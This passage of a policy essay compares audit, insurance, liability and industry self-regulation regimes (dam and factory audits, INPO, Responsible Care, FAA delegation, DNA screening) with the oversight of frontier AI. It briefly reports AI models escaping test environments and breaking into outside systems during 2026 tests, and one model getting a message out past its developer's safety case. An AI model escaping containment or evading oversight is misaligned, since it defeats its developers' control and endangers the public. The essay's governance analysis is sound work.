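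In the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response by RINA* (2018), RINA argues that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. It declined to release the audit report, citing legal reasons. KiK, the German retailer that bought most of the factory's output, had relied on other audits. In the Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK states that an independent auditor checked the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained.

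Pakistan's courts have not settled how the fire started. In 2020 a court sentenced two political party workers to death for arson, and in 2023 the Sindh High Court upheld the sentences. The High Court also ordered safety checks at every factory in Karachi (Dawn, 2023). The Supreme Court acquitted both men in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death* (Abbasi) reports that the judges saw no evidence that anyone had used chemicals to start the fire.

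The building made the fire deadlier, whatever started it. Forensic Architecture's *Outsourcing Risk* describes a computer simulation of how people would have escaped from versions of the factory that complied with the law, and attributes the scale of the death toll to inadequate fire safety. The human rights group ECCHR, which commissioned the simulation and supported a lawsuit against KiK, concludes in *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany* that a few more exits, usable stairs and clear signs would have saved many lives. Victims' groups also brought a complaint against RINA under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but RINA refused to sign the mediated settlement. In 2020 the Italian office handling the complaint recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture to the families, without accepting liability, and check more carefully in high-risk countries.

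Auditors can check whether a door is locked far more easily than they can measure the hazards of a frontier model. But a factory with locked exits runs normally on most days, so the scheme could certify unsafe factories for years without a disaster exposing the mistake. The scheme was corrected only after the fire it should have prevented, when Social Accountability International stopped RINA from issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan and, according to RINA, the fire-safety rules became much stricter.

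### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German auditor TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). TÜV SÜD is a separate company from TÜV Rheinland.

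Here the auditors did look at the right hazard. A dam's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load it has to bear. TÜV SÜD's staff reportedly calculated 1.09 for one important type of failure, when experts recommended at least 1.3. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany* alleges that the staff adopted a new and faulty calculation method under which the dam passed, instead of refusing to certify it. TÜV SÜD has not accepted responsibility.

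Vale had plenty of general warning, because another dam it part-owned in the same state had collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people. But there was little sign that the Brumadinho dam itself was about to fail. A panel of engineers hired by Vale's lawyers reported that the stored waste had suddenly turned liquid, and that the monitoring instruments had detected no significant movement beforehand.

Nearly eight years later, the courts are still deciding who was to blame. Criminal hearings of Vale and TÜV SÜD staff began in Brazil in February 2026 and should continue into 2027. In April, a higher court allowed the case against Vale's former chief executive to resume, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). In Munich, about 1,500 people are suing TÜV SÜD for around €600 million, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, but German prosecutors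 have not charged anyone. The Munich court announced in May that it would hear technical experts and witnesses, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reports that the engineers who certified the dam are among those due to testify. When hearings resumed in December, it was still unclear what one of them knew about the dam, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* (2026).

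A penalty that arrives after eight years can still deter auditors of dams, because dams stand for decades, but an AI developer would have replaced its models many times before the first verdict.

### Harm that exceeds what a company can pay

One advantage of liability over fixed rules is that it rises automatically with the risk, as the Institute for Law and AI points out in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). But the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that liability deters too little when a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for.

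Take a developer worth $1 trillion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion a year.

The developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion a year,

a tenth of the harm. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the world $5 billion a year and the developer at most $500 million. If it cost $2 billion a year, a developer that cared only about money would not install it. Raising the damages would change nothing, because the company is already bankrupt at $1 trillion.

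In practice the share would probably be less than a tenth. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* reports that under current American law, developers are liable only if victims prove that the developers failed to take well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. For a new kind of danger, there may be no such precautions. Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since they would suffer from it too, but the threat of a lawsuit adds little.

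### Where insurance helps and where it runs out

The usual remedy for the judgment-proof problem is compulsory insurance, like the insurance drivers must carry. Shavell pointed out that a firm will not buy enough voluntarily, because the premiums would cover harm it would otherwise never have to pay for.

An AI Frontiers essay, also published by the Institute for Law and AI, recommends compulsory insurance over auditors chosen by the developers. An auditor who wrongly passes a developer usually keeps the fee, whereas an insurer that misjudges the risk has to pay the claim. Insurance therefore addresses the conflict of interest that weakens private audits, and nuclear insurers already link cover to inspections.

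Insurers may also pay for precautions that no single client would. In LawAI's example, making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from the work than the owner does. One insurer covering all the frontier developers would similarly have reason to fund safety research for them to share. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. This would give them reason to watch each other, and they might set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

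Compulsory insurance solves the judgment-proof problem only if the insurer can pay more than the client. A haulage firm worth $1 million can buy $5 million of cover, but a trillion-dollar developer is worth more than almost any company that might insure it. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $700 billion of capital between them at the end of 2024, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and every other risk they insure. Even an enormous $20 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $10 trillion catastrophe and add only 2% to what the developer could pay.

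The insurer would lose the same $20 billion in a $20 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one, so it would concentrate on preventing the smaller, more likely accident. Its inspections would be useful for precautions that reduce both risks, such as secure test environments. But it would have little reason to demand an expensive safeguard against the worst outcomes. Compulsory insurance would make more difference at a start-up worth $5 billion, whose victims could otherwise collect very little.

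Insurers also need some idea of the odds, and they are already struggling with much simpler AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the authorities for permission to limit cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a way to verify clients' security.

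Financial markets could provide more money to cover losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments from a developer but lose their investment if a defined disaster occurs. Regulators could require each developer to issue a minimum amount. The price of the bonds would give a public estimate of the danger, made by investors with money at stake, and that estimate might be more useful than the coverage. The global catastrophe bond market was worth somewhat over $50 billion in 2025, which would not come close to covering the worst losses.

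A government could avoid the limit by charging for the risk in advance. Under the AI Disaster Insurance Program proposed by Trout (2024), developers of models above a certain size would have to pay a risk-based fee for every training run. The trillion-dollar developer could never pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, but it could afford the $10 billion a year that its risk costs everyone else. The fee would make the developer more careful only if it fell when the developer installed a good safeguard. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute is easy to measure, but if the fee depended on nothing else, developers who used the same amount would pay the same however careful they were. The agency setting the fee would also have to guess the odds. If the yearly chance of catastrophe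 were 1 in 10,000, the right fee would be $1 billion, and if it were 1 in 100, $100 billion.

### Learning from near misses

An industry can also learn about catastrophes from near misses. In October 1974, the crew of a United Airlines plane approaching Washington misread an ambiguous chart and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA plane on the same approach hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The US government then set up a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Because NASA is not the aviation regulator, pilots can report their own mistakes to it with much less fear of punishment.

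Near misses can make rare disasters measurable, because

yearly chance of catastrophe ≈ near misses per year × chance that one becomes a catastrophe.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 escapes by an AI model from its test environment would lead to a catastrophe. A developer could then keep its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe this way below 1 in 10,000 by averaging fewer than one escape every ten years. By the rule of three, about 30 developer-years without an escape would be enough to show this. Ten developers could do it in three years, whereas they would need 3,000 years if they counted only catastrophes. Judging by the number of models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, the industry is far from having such a record.

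The weak part of this calculation is the one-in-1,000 figure, which nobody has measured. If one escape in ten would become a catastrophe, the ten developers would need 300 years without an escape. Engineers can study how each near miss ended and what else would have had to go wrong, but that takes judgement as well as counting.

Fixing the causes of near misses also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A long period without near misses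 may therefore mean that a developer has become safe, or that only faults that rarely cause failures remain. Some disasters, such as the one at Brumadinho, may have no detectable near miss.

Brundage and colleagues want reviews after serious incidents. These reviews depend on developers admitting that an incident was serious, but a developer that could lose its certificate has a reason to call it minor. Aviation addressed this problem by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. An AI scheme could do the same, and punish hiding an incident much more severely than having one.

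Courts could also use near misses to restore some of the missing deterrence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion, a court could add $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. The court would need to estimate that probability, and juries may not be good at it.

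### Arguing from causes

A safety case can sometimes rule out a catastrophe without counting incidents. If the computers running a model have no connection to the internet, the model cannot break into another company over the internet, and auditors can confirm this by checking the wiring instead of waiting 30,000 years. The developer would still have to specify which catastrophe it had ruled out and under what conditions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says developers must make explicit claims because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

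How low a risk can such an argument establish? Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose that a safety case, if sound, puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Reviewers are 99% sure that it is sound, and think that if it isn't, the chance could be 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

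0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1/10,000.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Finding its mistakes would therefore help much more than lowering its risk estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, which would make almost no difference. A second team of reviewers would help, but less than one might hope, because reviewers of AI safety cases would probably share blind spots. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write the same program, their versions tend to fail on the same inputs, because some problems are hard for everybody.

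Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, even though it had a recently completed safety case. In an official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. OpenAI's safety case for training its models also had a gap, which the company discovered when one of the models got a message out.

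Still, a safety case is a better basis than a clean record for certifying protection against catastrophe. Reviewers can challenge each step of the argument, and when an incident contradicts a step, it is clear which one to repair.

### AI harms that auditors can count

Many harms from AI are not rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An auditor could ask clinicians to grade a random sample of 5,000 such conversations before a change to the chatbot and another 5,000 afterwards. If the share with dangerous replies fell from 2% to 1%, the clinicians would find about 50 cases instead of 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

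Ordinary certification could work well here. Users and their families bear much of the harm, so schools and parents have a reason to look for a label. Clinicians and patients' groups could help write the standard, and auditors could grade failures and set deadlines for fixing them, as forestry auditors do. The main obstacle is privacy, because the evidence is people's most personal conversations. Brundage and colleagues already include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks frontier audits should cover, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and information security.

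Putting all of these risks under one certificate would be a mistake. SA8000 covers eight areas, including wages, working hours, and health and safety, but buyers saw a single certificate for all of them. Similarly, a developer could earn a well-deserved certificate for how its chatbot treats distressed teenagers, and customers might take it as evidence that the company's next model could not help someone start a pandemic. Separate certificates would make that misunderstanding less likely, and would let the scheme for chronic harms improve before anyone solves the harder problem of certifying against rare, catastrophic ones.

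## Private safety regimes in industries that can cause disasters

Timber and clothing are unpromising models for preventing catastrophes, but some companies in more dangerous industries also inspect one another, or check their own products on the government's behalf. Nuclear power, offshore oil, chemicals, aviation and DNA manufacturing have tried or considered such arrangements. Researchers who look to these industries for guidance on AI tend to be hopeful. Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They consider industry bodies key to improving safety in both industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, found the work on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic".

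### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict regulation and told the industry to police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin every other owner. Officials told him that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an independent barony.

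*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examined INPO in detail as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied data from the site for two weeks, spent two weeks at the site, and took another one or two weeks to write the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. INPO discouraged checklists because it wanted plants to aim for excellence, not just compliance.

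INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. Between 10 and 15% of sites had a 3 or 4, and an executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

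Good grades spared utilities embarrassment and also lowered what they paid to insure their plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried. NEIL covers damage to the plant, decontamination and lost production, so its prices reflect losses that the owners would suffer themselves. Harm to the public comes under a separate federal scheme that limits the owners' liability.

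INPO could also turn to a regulator. Its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania from December 1984, including operators asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the plant kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to shut down in March 1987. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case established INPO's reputation as an organisation that utilities should not ignore, but it suggests that peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years.

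INPO describes its current rules in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. If it learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is told. It can suspend a member that refuses to fix a serious problem, and it gives NEIL copies of its inspection reports. It does not lobby or promote nuclear power. The public cannot read its reports, because INPO believes that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use their words against the plant. By contrast, the evaluators who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions want full control over what they publish. Secrecy is easier to defend in nuclear power because a government regulator also inspects the plants.

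### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). They also have fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, although INPO reports that shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO also reports that radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

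These improvements may have had other causes. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. Operators also gained experience, and from the 1990s plants' revenue in some electricity markets depended more directly on staying in service.

The record of major accidents settles less than one might expect. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have run for about 4,500 since without another accident on that scale. If the danger had never changed, the one accident would still have fallen in the first tenth of the record with a probability of

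500 / 5,000 = 10%.

Even that overstates the evidence, because the utilities founded INPO in response to the accident, so the period before INPO was bound to include an accident. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence, since shutdowns are common enough to count, but there was no similar group of reactors operating without INPO for comparison.

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in most of the ways that product certification does not. Its customers cannot see the hazard, an accident would mostly harm other people, and the worst accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency. The industry is also small, and its private safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has just 22 members. Because the danger comes from generating electricity rather than using it, INPO inspects production, as a scheme covering internal deployment of AI would have to.

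The main difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is how well safety can be verified. A nuclear inspector visits a fixed site with a familiar design and knows what a well-run control room looks like. INPO's rating of a plant is partly a judgment, but it draws on decades of operating data. No group of AI developers could assemble 20 peers who agreed on how to grade a rival's protection against a misaligned model.

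Nuclear utilities have also had financial reasons to cooperate on safety that frontier AI developers may lack. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so advice that prevents one can pay for itself. An AI safeguard against a catastrophe may only slow a product down. For INPO's first two decades, most utilities were also regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by sharing their best methods. A frontier developer that shared a better way to train or monitor its models might help a rival take its customers.

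An AI version of INPO would be affordable. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or less than $4 million per utility. But INPO matches industry salaries to attract inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect, and an AI version that did the same would have to pay more, because leading AI researchers earn far more than nuclear engineers.

INPO is now having trouble attracting developers of new reactors. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026. Several said it was too early to commit, or did not answer. *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that TerraPower became a full member in July. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture was strong. When private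 oversight works, a regulator may step back, even though the regulator's presence may be what makes that oversight effective.

### Why oil companies are harder to organise

On 20 April 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and spilling oil into the sea for months. BP, the well's operator, had reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But the inquiry into a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, had already found that managers measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, while neglecting the hazards that cause explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it paid more attention to harmful chatbot answers than to how it contained its research models.

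A survey of the crew weeks before the blowout found the rig "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management, but 46% of respondents thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger. The second finding was more useful, and an auditor who looked only at the overall result would have missed it.

The Deepwater Horizon commission asked whether oil companies should create a private safety body like the nuclear industry's INPO, and saw good reasons for it. An accident at one company hurts them all, and the companies can afford thorough inspections. The government owns the seabed and could make membership a condition of drilling there. Private inspectors could also supply expertise that government agencies struggle to hire.

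Frontier developers have the money too, and governments are short of AI experts for the same reason. The developers' shared reputation is a weaker motive, but the largest difference is in public authority. An oil company needs a federal lease to drill offshore, but no American law requires a developer to get a licence before training a model, so a private AI safety body could not help the government withhold one.

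The commission also gave reasons for caution. The oil industry was more fragmented than nuclear power. It drilled in changing locations and kept introducing new technology, so inspectors had fewer constant features to compare. Companies feared that visiting engineers would learn their secrets, and wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to claims under competition law.

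Fragmentation largely disappears as an obstacle in frontier AI, where inspectors could visit every developer several times a year, but the other obstacles get worse. Models change faster than drilling equipment. INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from competitors would be very hard to copy, because a rival's engineer who spent two weeks inside a laboratory could learn enough about its training methods to save months of work. Permanent staff, or people seconded from universities and government institutes, would reduce this problem but would know less about the newest systems.

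The commission's firmest advice was to keep the new body separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote many of the industry's safety standards and was also its chief lobbyist. API had resisted a federal plan to require every offshore company to have a complete safety-management system. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The government had adopted many of those standards as regulations. Despite the commission's advice, the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside API in 2011.

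Comparing regions gives stronger evidence about regulation than the blowout does. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, so it is hard to attribute the gap to the character of the companies. Britain and Norway required operators to show how they managed their main hazards, while the United States relied more on specific rules. Working conditions and the mix of companies also differed, so regulation may not explain the whole gap.

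### Responsible Care without sanctions

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985 and reached the United States in 1989. The American trade association made it a condition of membership. Firms had to adopt more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. For roughly the first decade, the programme did not require outside checks. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it never expelled a member for falling short.

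King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this arrangement reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. To avoid treating a pound of arsenic like a pound of alcohol, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit each year, and compared that with what each plant did emit:

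relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

King and Lenox gave each firm a score by averaging the scaled results across its plants. A falling score meant that the firm was improving faster than its industry. They could then compare members of Responsible Care with firms that had not joined.

Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made things worse, though more confident that it had not helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and without non-members for comparison, this general trend could easily have been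 credited to Responsible Care.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised this method because few firms joined or left during the period, and because firms that join may differ in ways the data do not show. They predicted membership partly from conditions at a firm's other plants, which should affect the decision to join but not emissions at the plant they were studying. They also found no reduction in pollution, and in some versions of the analysis members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxic air pollution for their size.

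Membership does seem to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is uncertain. Firms may have followed the advice that protected them and neglected the rest, since an explosion wrecks the owner's plant while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

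From 2005, members had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. The study could have missed a small benefit, but its result is a reason not to assume that outside audits will make a weak programme effective.

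Barnett and King found that Responsible Care reduced the fall in other companies' share prices when one company had an accident. Taken with the pollution studies, this is troubling, because a programme that reassures investors without reducing its members' pollution weakens one of the pressures on them to improve. King and Lenox write that such a programme may be a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike. Frontier AI safety frameworks in which companies choose their own targets and grade their own progress run the same risk.

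### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Aviation is often the most encouraging comparison, since flying became much safer as it grew. It also has a version of private certification. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design, because it could never employ enough engineers to check every component of an airliner. The Deepwater Horizon commission praised this arrangement in 2011 as a good example of industry and government sharing experts.

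In 2009, Boeing joined a system that let it manage the engineers who acted for the FAA. The FAA had previously appointed and supervised them more directly. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw it. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, according to a 2020 timeline by the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

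The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

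In its final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test. The pilot considered that delay catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

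After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules. The House committee took this as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed. The case shows the difference between reviewing whether a product complies with the rules and reviewing whether the rules are adequate, and it arose in an industry with far more experience of writing standards than the AI industry has.

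The FAA was also slow to act once it had estimated the risk. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The FAA warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash followed within five months of the first.

Congress tightened the rules for this delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. The FAA kept delegating because it still needed the manufacturers' engineers. The White House accord on AI calls for each signatory to have an internal team that checks its controls. Such a team could know as much as Boeing's engineers and face the same pressure, without any equivalent of the FAA overseeing it.

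Aviation shares fewer of frontier AI's difficulties than nuclear power does. It shares some, since only a few companies build large airliners and passengers cannot inspect the software. But passengers and crew are on board when a plane fails, and airlines lose customers and aircraft. Most of the danger comes after certification, and investigators can usually establish the cause of a crash from the flight recorders.

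### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research, but a skilled customer might use it to assemble a dangerous virus. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check customers' identities and compare ordered sequences with those of known pathogens. The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

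That market share overstates the protection, because a criminal turned away by one company can order from another, and the remaining 20% of capacity is far more than anyone would need. An AI safety scheme has the same weakness against misuse when one capable model stays outside it. Companies that screen also pay for software and expert reviewers, so those that do not can charge less.

Membership is also weak evidence that the screening works. In a test described in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, with the FBI's knowledge. They disguised the fragments with simple tricks, such as splitting the sequence and attaching harmless DNA, and 36 of the providers sent them. The fragments were not an infectious virus, and the test covered the determined evasion that screening is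 meant to stop, not careless ordering.

AI has made screening harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. The developers then updated their software, which caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is a good example of private cooperation, because the researchers warned the companies and waited for the fix before publishing.

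The consortium has had little government support. In 2024, the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

Outsiders can test a gene synthesis company's whole screening system by placing an order, without seeing the company's software or asking its permission. AI developers could copy this advantage, because testers can attack a public chatbot through an ordinary account. However, this method cannot test models deployed only internally, and it gives outsiders no power over a company that fails.

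### Certifying countries instead of companies

Every private scheme has trouble with companies that stay outside it, especially those abroad. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an international organisation certify countries whose own regulators hold AI developers to an agreed minimum standard.

Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose makers had used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country would have to adopt these restrictions itself to keep its certificate, so a government that declined to enforce them would lose its own access to the market. This would counter the usual temptation for governments to leave enforcement to others and avoid losing trade.

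Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies for aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The United States stops airlines from opening new American routes if it finds that their government falls short of international standards. In finance, countries with weak controls on money laundering can be put on a public list, which makes banks elsewhere wary of customers from there.

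The plan would reduce two problems that a private club of developers cannot solve. A foreign company that ignored the rules would put its country's trade at risk. Each country's regulators would inspect its own developers, so developers would not have to open their laboratories to foreign inspectors, who might pass secrets to a rival.

But governments would first need to agree on a minimum standard, and an international body cannot certify that a regulator applies tests that do not exist yet. Customs officers could not tell by inspecting a car whether its designers had used an uncertified AI model. Import bans would do little to stop a criminal from using downloaded weights. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could continue dangerous work by calling it military.

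Another difficulty is that shutting the United States or China out of trade in AI would hurt the countries enforcing the ban, whereas shutting out a small country would do them little harm. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries could start and admit others later. This makes agreement easier, but it also means that countries left out lose less.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the objection that software is too intangible for international control. A finished model is easy to copy, but training one at the frontier takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can track more easily. This supports controls on training more than controls on how people use the model afterwards.

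The 737 MAX shows that relying on even a well-regarded national regulator can go wrong. Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's certification of the plane. After the second crash, China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States only on 13 March. A system that certified countries would spread a good regulator's mistakes around the world along with its good work.

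### What the comparison can and cannot establish

The table compares these regimes with the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) on the five ways frontier AI differs from most certified products. "Public backstop" means a regulator or court that can act when the private arrangement fails.

| Regime | Hidden hazard, harm mostly to others | Few producers | Danger before sale | Weak outside verification | Rare catastrophe | Public backstop |
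|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | Yes | No | Yes, in the forest | No | No | Varies by country |
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the plant | No | Yes | Strong |
| US offshore oil before 2010 | Yes | Partly | Yes, at the well | Partly | Yes | Weak |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes | No | Yes, in the plant | Yes | Partly | Government rules, but no sanctions within the scheme |
| FAA delegation to Boeing | Partly; passengers share the risk | Yes | Mostly no | Yes, for MCAS | Yes | Strong in law, weak in use |
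| Gene synthesis consortium | Yes | No | Mostly no | Partly; testers can place orders | Yes | Weak |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited, but growing |

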